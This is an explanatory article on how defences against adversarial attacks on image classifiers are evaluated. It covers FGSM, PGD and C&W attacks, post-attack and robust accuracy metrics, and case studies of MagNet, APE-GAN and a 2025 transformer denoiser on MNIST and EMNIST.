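# Evaluating defences against adversarial attacks by prediction accuracy after the attack: what recovery measurements show about robustness

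## What accuracy after an attack measures

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input that makes the system give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. An attacker alters a picture by an amount that a person would ignore, and the label changes. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they usually judge one by attacking a set of test images, passing them through the defence and counting how many the classifier then labels correctly. The meaning of that count depends on the attack, how much the attacker could change and which images were counted.

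Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled 98.63% of the test images correctly. It classified one image of a 7 as "7" with a confidence of 0.9986. They then changed each pixel of that image by at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network classified it as "1" with a confidence of 0.7069.

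Their defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classification, instead of the usual 256, in the hope of removing small changes. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are about 0.067 apart, so a background pixel that the attack raised from 0 to 0.15 is rounded to 0.133 and keeps most of the change. Over the whole test set, a stronger attack with the same limit of 0.15 cut accuracy to 32.47%, and rounding the attacked images raised it to 46.56%.

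### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

A classifier takes an input x. For a 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit, x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The softmax function turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so people can treat them as probabilities. The 0.9986 above is one of these. The label C(x) is the class with the largest of these numbers.

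In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network with different training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a later guide to testing defences, gives the usual definition, under which an input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. A footnote adds that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original x correctly. This choice can change the reported figures by several percentage points.

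The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. It has a meaning only together with a distance, and three distances are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

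The same budget permits very different changes under L∞ and L2. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image move by 0.15, the L∞ distance is 0.15 and the L2 distance is 0.15 × √784, or 4.2. Some budgets are too large to be informative. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. For L2, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so claims of robustness beyond that distance are not credible.

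All of these distances approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that none does so perfectly. A fairly large L∞ budget is defensible on digits because nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink, and people can still read the image after a change of 0.25. This is also part of why digits are unusually easy to defend.

### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong label the attacker wants, such as "harmless" when a scanner checks a malicious program.

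A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only observe the model from outside. Some papers let the black-box attacker see the predicted probabilities, some only the label, and some limit the number of queries. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and usually knows everything except some parameters, but readers have to check each paper's definition, especially for this term.

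Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key is public. A defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. To refute a claim of robustness, an attack must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack within an L∞ budget of 0.1 may be a useful finding, but it does not refute the claim.

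### Three standard attacks

Training a neural network changes its parameters θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y of input x. Most attacks keep θ fixed and change x to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it with the formula

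x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every pixel by the full ε. In practice, one then clips the result to keep all pixels between 0 and 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε · m · n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.15, these small changes add up to a shift of 5.9 because they all move the score in the same direction. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

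FGSM is exact for some linear models, but the loss of a real network curves, and one long step can miss errors that lie within the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With xₖ for the image after k steps and α for the step size,

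xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Π denotes projection, which brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For L∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget, and an evaluator can run it from several starting points and keep the worst result for each image.

The extra steps in PGD can lower accuracy well below its level after FGSM. Hummel and colleagues attacked the same undefended network with both, using 20 steps of size 0.01 for PGD. At ε = 0.05 the attacks hardly differed, with accuracies of 95.03% after FGSM and 93.90% after PGD. At ε = 0.15 accuracy was 60.20% after FGSM and 32.47% after PGD, and at ε = 0.20 it was 27.89% and 6.02%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look almost twice as resistant at ε = 0.15 as it did under PGD.

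The third attack, C&W, takes its name from Carlini and Wagner and answers a different question. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and try to cause an error within it. C&W looks for the smallest change δ that causes one. In its L2 form, with t for the wrong label that the attacker wants, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( (largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t) − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change to the image small. The function f measures how far the logit of the target class t is below the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target and reaches zero when the target's logit matches the highest of the others. With κ above zero, the search continues until the target's logit is higher by a margin of κ, which produces a more confident error. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner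 find a good value by bisection. They write the attacked image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value while the pixels stay between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner chose f by experiment, comparing seven candidates. They found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier work had mostly suggested.

The C&W attack returns a distance for each image, and any working attack should succeed every time if the distance is unlimited. To get an accuracy from these distances, evaluators pick a budget ε and count an image as correct if the attack needed a distance greater than ε.

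### The metrics, on one set of counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. One has to say which model, because adding a defence usually changes this figure as well. Post-attack accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model labels correctly, for one named attack at one named strength. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, and it needs a stated denominator. The recovered fraction expresses how much of the damage a defence repairs:

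recovered fraction = (post-attack accuracy with the defence − post-attack accuracy without it) ÷ (clean accuracy without the defence − post-attack accuracy without it)

A value of 0 means that the defence recovered none of the accuracy lost to the attack, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. For the rounding defence of Hummel and colleagues, the value is (46.56 − 32.47) ÷ (98.63 − 32.47), or about 0.21.

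The table below uses invented counts for an untargeted attack on 1,000 test images, with the same classifier tested with and without a defence in front of it. The columns separate the 900 images that the undefended classifier labels correctly before any attack from the 100 it gets wrong. The last row assumes somebody has checked every allowed change to every image, which is not possible in practice.

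| Images labelled correctly | All 1,000 | The 900 initially correct | The other 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Undefended, after the attack | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| Defended, no attack | 880 | 840 | 40 |
| Defended, after the attack | 630 | 600 | 30 |
| Defended, under every allowed change | 400 | 385 | 15 |

Dividing by 1,000 in the first case and by 900 in the second gives two sets of results for the same experiment.

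| Metric | All 1,000 images | Only the 900 initially correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean accuracy, defended | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Post-attack accuracy, undefended | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| Post-attack accuracy, defended | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Robust accuracy, defended | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Attack success rate, undefended | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| Attack success rate, defended | 37.0% | 33.3% |
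| Recovered fraction | 57.1% | 52.4% |

Leaving out the 100 images raises the defended post-attack accuracy by almost four points and lowers the recovered fraction by almost five. This choice alone can therefore make a defence look better or worse, depending on the metric. The recovered fraction falls because 30 of the 100 excluded images were classified correctly with the defence. When all images are included, these 30 count as recovered even though the attack did not cause their misclassification.

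A third possible denominator is the 880 clean images that the defended model labelled correctly. If all 630 of its correct answers after the attack are for images in that group, the attack succeeded on 250 of the 880, a success rate of 28.4%. The figures 37.0%, 33.3% and 28.4% all describe the same attack run on the same model.

It can be useful to count all test images or only those classified correctly before the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) kept only initially correct images when studying the step at which PGD first causes an error, since an image that is wrong from the start has no such step. For the accuracy figures, Durgule used all 10,000 test images. Counting all images keeps errors on clean images in the result, but it also makes the attack look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who will accept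 any wrong label doesn't need to change the image in 20% of cases.

The recovered fraction has two further weaknesses. It ignores the defended model's clean accuracy, so it does not reflect the invented defence's net loss of 20 correctly classified clean images. And when the attack is weak, the formula divides by a very small number. At ε = 0.02, PGD lowered the accuracy of Hummel and colleagues' network by only 1.05 points, or 105 images out of 10,000. A defence that happened to correct ten of those would have a recovered fraction of nearly 10%.

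### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

Write correct(x′) = 1 if the classifier labels x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

robust accuracy = average over test images x of [ minimum of correct(x′) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Robust accuracy uses the minimum over all allowed changes because an image counts as correct only if none of them causes an error. An attack tries some of these changes and returns one. If that change causes an error, the minimum is 0. If it does not, the minimum may still be 0, because a change the attack never tried might have caused one. Post-attack accuracy is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy, provided that the attack stays within the budget.

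The estimate of robustness fell for one model that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on MNIST and tested at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Every row uses the same network and budget, so the network's robust accuracy is the same in each. These runs show only that it is at most 89.3%.

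Combining several attacks image by image gives a tighter estimate of robust accuracy than the best attack alone. Suppose a second attack on the invented defended model leaves 500 images correct where the first left 630, and only 450 images survive both. The estimate is then 45%, not 50%. Carlini and colleagues ask for this per-image figure, which is still five points above the 40% that the complete check gave. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the label. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly ones designed with the proof in mind, and they cover only the images examined.

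Leaving the image unchanged counts as an allowed change, since its distance from the original is 0. The minimum in the formula therefore includes correct(x), and an image that the model already gets wrong scores 0. So robust accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy of the same model on the same images. It also cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

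Accuracy after an attack can exceed clean accuracy, because an attack that always alters the image may accidentally turn a wrong prediction into a correct one. A measurement above clean accuracy cannot be the robust accuracy, and the evaluator can lower it by adding the untouched image to the list of attacks.

Many papers use the term "robust accuracy" for post-attack accuracy. Durgule, for example, defines it as the share of inputs still classified correctly under a fixed attack, PGD with 20 steps and three restarts. The figure depends closely on the attack budget, ε. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, Durgule's network trained against attacks at ε = 0.1 kept 72.98% accuracy at that budget and 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

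### Pre-generated and adaptive attacks

Hummel and colleagues generated their attacked images against the undefended network and then rounded them. This is a pre-generated attack, which takes no account of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and targets the complete system, here the rounding and the network together. The two can give very different results, because a defence can stop an existing attack just by disturbing its gradients (gradient masking), while leaving adversarial examples that an adjusted attack can find. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere because its output is flat between jumps, so an attacker would replace it with a smooth approximation, a technique known as BPDA. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". Like any accuracy measured after an attack,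 the 46.56% is an upper estimate of robustness, and probably a loose one. Hummel and colleagues present the defence as an illustration and do not claim that it is robust.

### MNIST and EMNIST

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. The handwriting comes from collections that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced each digit to its writer and found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images and only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are so much cleaner that they contribute little to the total error. Attacks take a lot of computing, and an evaluator who saves time by attacking only the first 1,000 images tests only the harder handwriting. Accuracy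 after the attack would probably be higher on the last 1,000.

The MNIST test set originally had 60,000 images. Its makers cut it to 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. A small network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones, which suggests that the official set is slightly easier.

Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) extended MNIST to letters with *EMNIST*. They converted all 814,255 characters of a larger NIST database into the MNIST format and released them in six arrangements, or splits.

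| Split | Classes | Training images | Test images | Equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By_Class | 62 | 697,932 | 116,323 | no |
| By_Merge | 47 | 697,932 | 116,323 | no |
| Balanced | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 | yes |
| Letters | 26 or 37 | 124,800 or 88,800 | 20,800 or 14,800 | yes |
| Digits | 10 | 240,000 | 40,000 | yes |
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | yes |

By_Class keeps digits, capitals and small letters in separate classes. By_Merge combines the capital and small forms of 15 letters whose two forms look alike, such as C and O. Nearly half the characters in these two splits are digits, so overall accuracy depends heavily on how well a model classifies digits. Balanced takes an equal number of images from each By_Merge class. The split named MNIST is the same size as the original MNIST but contains a slightly different selection of digits, because Cohen and colleagues had to equalise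 the classes, which are not quite equally frequent in the original.

Letters are harder to classify than digits. With a simple network of 10,000 hidden units, Cohen and colleagues reached about 78% on Balanced and 85% on Letters, against 96 to 97% on Digits. Many of the errors on Letters confuse I with L or G with Q, which are often ambiguous even without an attack. Stronger networks do better, but they still make more errors on unattacked letters than on unattacked digits. For letters, accuracy after an attack therefore depends more on whether it is computed over all images or only those classified correctly before the attack.

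The double entries for Letters reflect inconsistent class and image counts in the sources. Cohen and colleagues describe 26 classes in their text, one for each letter of the alphabet, but list 37 classes and 103,600 images in their table. NIST's page for the dataset gives 26 classes and 145,600 images. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "emnist-letters"* gives the same total as NIST, while TensorFlow's *emnist* catalogue page repeats the 37-class figures. The 37-class version has 2,400 training and 400 test images per class, the same as Balanced, which also has 37 classes once the digits are removed, so it may be the letters of Balanced. Accuracies on "EMNIST Letters" from two papers are hard to compare unless both state the number of classes and test images.

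## MagNet: recovery measured with attacks that ignored the defence

The rounding defence of Hummel and colleagues recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that PGD had removed, while MagNet seemed to recover nearly all the accuracy removed by the C&W attack. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, reported that their defence raised a classifier's accuracy on attacked MNIST images from 0.0% to 99.5%. However, they had computed these adversarial images against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, computed new adversarial images against the classifier together with copies of the defence, and 99% of these attacks succeeded.

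### How MagNet works

MagNet consists of several autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input, usually by compressing and then reconstructing it. Meng and Chen train theirs only on unmodified images, minimising the mean squared difference between input and output. They assume that images of digits fill a thin region, called the manifold, in the space of all possible 784-pixel images. An autoencoder trained only on digits should reproduce digits almost exactly and other images badly, with outputs that look more like digits than the inputs did.

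On MNIST, the defence processes an image x in four steps:

1. Two detectors, each with its own autoencoder AE, measure the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖. One uses the L2 distance and the other uses L1, which adds up the absolute changes in all pixels.
2. If either error is above its threshold, MagNet rejects the image as adversarial and gives it no label.
3. Otherwise the reformer, also an autoencoder, redraws the image.
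4. The classifier labels the redrawn image.

Meng and Chen set the thresholds so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of 5,000 clean images kept out of training. Lower thresholds would catch smaller attacks but also reject more clean images.

The detectors are meant for large changes, which take an image far from the manifold, and the reformer for small ones. Meng and Chen tested this division on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by raising the C&W attack's confidence margin κ from 0 to 100. The defence relied mainly on the reformer at low κ and on the detectors at high κ. At intermediate κ, neither was fully effective, and the combined score dipped but stayed above 80%.

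MagNet is trained only on clean images, so it is not tied to a particular attack, and the classifier needs no retraining. Both are advantages over defences that must first be trained on examples of an attack.

### The MNIST figures

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on 1,000 MNIST images with ten untargeted attacks. Clean accuracy was 99.4% without the defence and 99.1% with it. In the table, "iterative" is FGSM in many small steps, which is PGD without the random start. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step to search for the nearest point at which the label changes. The last column gives the recovered fraction, calculated from their figures.

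| Attack | Budget | Undefended | With MagNet | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 1.23 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 1.07 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 1.14 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 1.02 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.98 |
| Iterative, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 1.03 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | none | 19.1% | 99.4% | 1.00 |
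| C&W, L2 | none | 0.0% | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| C&W, L∞ | none | 0.0% | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| C&W, L0 | none | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.93 |

The attacks in the first rows are very weak. An ε of 0.005, one thirtieth of the 0.15 that Hummel and colleagues allowed, changes each pixel by about 1.3 of the 255 grey levels. FGSM at this strength lowered the undefended accuracy by 2.6 points, so the 100.0% consists mostly of images that the model classified correctly even without the defence. The evaluation of a later defence, TopoReformer, uses the same attack strengths on MNIST and EMNIST.

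The accuracies without a defence are also surprisingly low for such small changes. Hummel and colleagues' network lost about one point to PGD at ε = 0.02, while Meng and Chen's lost 27 points to the iterative attack at half that ε. In Vacanti and Van Looveren's *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), FGSM brought an MNIST classifier down to 91.1% only when ε was raised to 0.1, whereas Meng and Chen report the same accuracy at 0.010. Meng and Chen's classifier may have been unusually fragile, or the papers may measure ε on different scales.

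With the iterative L2 attack, MagNet scored 99.2% at a budget of 0.5 and 100.0% at 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the same attack gave 76.3% at 0.25 and 83.3% at 0.50. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so robust accuracy at the larger budget is at most the lower figure in each pair. Larger changes are easier to detect, so an attacker who knew about the detectors would make smaller ones.

### Rejection counted as success

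Taken literally, nine of the ten figures with MagNet mean that the defended classifier was more accurate under attack than on clean inputs, where its accuracy was 99.1%.

Meng and Chen's definition of a correct decision explains this. On a clean image, MagNet has to give the right label, and a rejection is an error. On an attacked image, either the right label or a rejection counts as correct. A badly written 4 that the classifier mistakes for a 9 is therefore an error when the image is clean, but a success if someone has attacked the image and a detector rejects it. By this rule, a defence that rejected every input would score 100% after any attack and 0% on clean images.

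The table counts rejected images and correctly classified images together as successes. At ε = 0.005, the changes to the images are so small that the detectors probably let most of them pass, and rejections need to account for only about the last percentage point of accuracy. For the stronger attacks, rejections could make up a much larger share of the successes.

Rejecting an attacked image does not restore its label, though counting the rejection as a success is reasonable when refusing an input is safe, as it may be for a program that screens uploaded files. Under MagNet's rule, a defence that rejects 950 of 1,000 attacked images scores 95%, the same as a defence that restores the labels of 950. To tell them apart, a reader needs the shares of attacked images that each defence rejected, labelled correctly and labelled wrongly, and the share of clean images it rejected.

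Tests that don't count rejected images as successes give mixed results for autoencoders. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on MNIST in which a reformer of MagNet's type restored the right label for 50.0% of images after FGSM and 62.1% after C&W. Vacanti and Van Looveren reached 98.9% after C&W with an ordinary autoencoder of their own. The autoencoders, attack settings and images counted all differed, so neither result shows how much of MagNet's 99.5% came from its reformer.

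### A larger budget or a better-informed attacker

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tested MagNet as a comparison for their own defence, Defense-GAN. After an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3, sixty times the smallest L∞ budget in the MagNet paper's table, a classifier defended by MagNet scored 19.1% on MNIST. The same classifier scored 21.7% without a defence, so MagNet slightly lowered its accuracy.

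The budget and the attacker's knowledge both changed between the 100.0% and 19.1% results, so the budget alone may not explain the drop. The 19.1% result came from a white-box attack, in which FGSM used the gradient of the classifier and the defence together. Samangouei and colleagues also built their own version of MagNet, and they describe only a reformer. Without detectors, MagNet could not have been credited for rejecting images.

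Samangouei and colleagues also ran FGSM at the same ε = 0.3 for an attacker who knew neither the classifier nor the defence. This attacker trained a substitute classifier, starting from 150 images and querying the real classifier for labels, and then attacked the substitute. On the classifier where MagNet had scored 19.1% against the better-informed attacker, it now scored 69.4% or 67.1%, depending on the substitute. The budget and the autoencoder were unchanged, so the difference of about 50 points came from what the attacker knew. Across all eight pairings of classifier and substitute, MagNet scored between 46.3% and 75.7%, and in one pairing it lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 67.6%.

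Vacanti and Van Looveren varied the attack budget but not the attacker's knowledge. Their attacker knew the classifier and ignored the autoencoder, which they trained with mean squared error, as in MagNet. Without the defence, the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs was 99.3%.

| ε for FGSM | Undefended | With the autoencoder | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
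| 0.2 | 50.1% | 98.2% | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 17.1% | 96.1% | 0.96 |

This autoencoder's accuracy fell only three points when the budget tripled. The budget may have mattered more for the version that Samangouei and colleagues built, which did much worse at ε = 0.3 even against a less informed attacker. Still, the 19.1% is mainly evidence about a white-box attacker and should not be used to measure MagNet at a larger budget.

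Vacanti and Van Looveren call an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence "grey-box", while Meng and Chen call the same attacker "black-box".

Other papers then reused the 19.1%. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) openly states that it copied the figure from Samangouei and colleagues, and compares it with its own measurement of the undefended classifier, 14.65%. This changes MagNet's recovered fraction from −0.03 in the first paper to +0.05 in the second. MagNet did slight harm in the original experiment, but it appears to help slightly in *Defense-VAE* because the two accuracies in the formula come from different experiments.

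### Attacking through copies of the defence

When Meng and Chen ran the C&W attack against MagNet's reformer, every resulting image fooled it, and they did not claim that MagNet withstands a white-box attacker. They argued that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples and that a defender can only make them hard to find. They therefore proposed a grey-box attacker, who knows everything about the classifier and knows the defence's structure, training data and training procedure, but not the defence's parameters.

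To counter this attacker, MagNet's designers trained eight autoencoders together, with a penalty for similarity between them, and picked one at random as the reformer. They tested this on CIFAR-10 without the detectors, because the published C&W attack could handle only one network. Each attack targeted one of the eight autoencoders. Accuracy was practically zero when MagNet used the targeted autoencoder, above 90% when it used another, and about 81% when it chose at random.

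That 81% is the average of seven cases at about 92.5% and one at zero. It holds only if the attacker prepares for a single autoencoder, although a grey-box attacker knows enough to train any number of them.

Carlini and Wagner trained 32. They used the code that Meng and Chen had released, and none of the 32 was among the 16 that they gave to the defender. For an image x and a randomly chosen wrong label t, they then searched for an image x′ that would fool all of their copies at once:

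minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( (largest Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ with i ≠ t) − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The first term keeps the change small, as in the ordinary C&W attack. In ℓ_c, Rⱼ(x′) is the image after the attacker's reformer j redraws it, and Z gives the classifier's logits for that image. The sum reaches its minimum when the logit for t exceeds all others by a margin of κ, whichever reformer redraws the image. In ℓ_d, Dⱼ(x′) is the reconstruction error in detector j, and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. This term is zero only when the image passes every detector. Carlini and Wagner found c and d by bisection and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

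The attack has to transfer, meaning that images made to fool the attacker's autoencoders must also fool the defender's. To make this more likely, Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 instead of 0 and made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, with thresholds that reject 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. An image that gets past 32 strict detectors will probably also get past a more lenient one that it was not made to fool.

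On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The mean L2 distance between the original and attacked images was 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time, with a mean distance of 0.45 compared with 0.30.

MagNet made the attacker's work harder, increasing the mean change on MNIST by 37% to 2.25. That is still small, about a quarter of the median distance from a digit to the most similar one with another label. The smallest sufficient changes are probably below 2.25, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack and required a particular wrong label each time. The attacks in Meng and Chen's table accept any wrong label.

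The two papers report different quantities. Carlini and Wagner give a success rate with no limit on the distance, and an average distance. With no limit, MagNet's accuracy is at most about 1%. Finding its accuracy at a budget of, say, 1.5 would require the distance for every image. Carlini and Wagner's result refutes the claim of grey-box security, but it does not provide corrected figures for Meng and Chen's table.

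### APE-GAN and images that moved further away

While working on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner noticed a similar defence, *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017). Like MagNet, it redraws each image before classification, but it uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G learns to turn attacked images into clean ones. The discriminator learns to distinguish G's output from real clean images, and G uses the discriminator's output to learn to produce more realistic images. Unlike MagNet, APE-GAN trains on attacked images, made with FGSM.

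To attack the defence, Carlini and Wagner replaced the logits Z(x′) in the C&W attack with Z(G(x′)), so that the attack accounts for what the generator will do to the image. This white-box attack succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distance, which measures how much the attack changed the image, rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST, an increase of only 6%, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also measured how far the attacked images were from the originals before and after the generator processed them. The mean distance rose from 4.3 to 5.8, so the generator had made the images less like the originals, and faint lines that the attack had drawn became stronger. The size of this effect is uncertain, because they do not state the dataset or the distance measure for these two figures, and 4.3 matches neither 2.17 nor 0.72. Even so, the increase shows that an attacker who knows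 the purifier can choose a change that it amplifies, because a purifier learns to clean up only the kinds of change in its training data.

### An attacker who had never heard of MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew that MagNet was there. This leaves open whether Meng and Chen's results would hold if the attacker did not know. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested that case with an attack called EAD, for elastic-net attack. It adds one term to the quantity that C&W minimises:

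minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β · ‖δ‖₁

The added L1 term discourages many small changes. At each step, EAD sets any pixel change smaller than β to zero and shrinks the others by β, so the remaining changes are concentrated in the pixels that most affect the label.

Lu and colleagues computed C&W and EAD attacks against the undefended classifier, using 1,000 MNIST images that it labelled correctly. They then passed the resulting images to MagNet and counted rejections as correct, following MagNet's own rule. The attacker had the same knowledge in both cases, but with κ = 15, MagNet scored 90% after the C&W attack and 9.7% after EAD with β = 0.1.

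Giving each layer of MagNet's autoencoders 256 filters instead of 3 helped against C&W, but EAD's best success rate rose from 90.2% to 94.3%. With 3 filters, adding detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the autoencoder lowered EAD's best rate to 55.6%. Both changes together gave 66.3%. The extra detectors reduced clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.8%.

Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published results, even with the training settings that Meng and Chen had provided. Their version's lowest score against C&W was about 90%, whereas Meng and Chen had reported more than 99% at every κ from 0 to 40. Some of the vulnerability to EAD may therefore be specific to Lu and colleagues' version, but the difference between the versions is unlikely to explain a fall of 80 points within theirs.

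### What pre-generated attacks are good for

Meng and Chen reported that MagNet failed against white-box attacks. They also wrote that they could not rule out that MagNet did well because the attacks of the time were too weak. Results with the later EAD attack showed that this was a real possibility.

Pre-generated attacks are still useful as a first check, because they take little effort to run and a defence that fails against them needs no further testing. Lu and colleagues therefore treat them as the baseline evaluation. They can also represent a real attacker, such as someone who prepares images against a public classifier without knowing that a company has put a purifier in front of it. The measured accuracy is then relevant, but only for the attacks tested.

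Repairing images that have already been attacked is another real task. The owner of a tampered collection may want to recover the correct labels. If the attacker changed the images before the repair method existed, the attack could not have been adapted to it. Accuracy on pre-generated attacks is then the right measure, provided that the test attacks resemble those in the collection. Adaptive attacks are necessary only if the owner later uses the method on new images from people who may have studied it.

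Carlini and Wagner recommend attacking a copy of any defence that claims grey-box security. An attacker who lacks the exact parameters can still do much better than by transferring attacks from an undefended model.

### A transformer denoiser from 2025

In October 2025, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Trans-defense* that they had achieved recovery on MNIST almost as complete as MagNet's, against much larger changes to the images. Their purifier uses a wavelet transform to split an image into a coarse version and fine detail, because they had found that attacks mostly disturb the detail. A transformer, a network that relates different parts of its input to one another, then combines the two and redraws the image. They then freeze the purifier and retrain the classifier on attacked images that have passed through it.

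Their undefended classifier had a clean accuracy of 99.10%, which PGD reduced to 9.67%. The denoiser alone raised this to 89.83%, and the denoiser with the retrained classifier raised it to 98.37%, a recovered fraction of 0.99. The defence cannot reject an image, so an image counts as a success only if it is labelled correctly.

Pramanick and colleagues do not say what their attacker knows. Their procedure suggests that they attacked the original classifier and then passed the images to the denoiser. If so, the attacker knew neither the denoiser nor the new parameters of the retrained classifier. All four attacks are versions of FGSM or PGD. The MNIST attacks used ε = 0.3 in training and 0.2 in testing, so the defence was trained on larger changes than it was tested on. The denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients, so an attacker could run PGD through it and the classifier together,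 much as Carlini and Wagner did with APE-GAN. Without such a test, the 98.37% applies to an attacker who ignores the denoiser.

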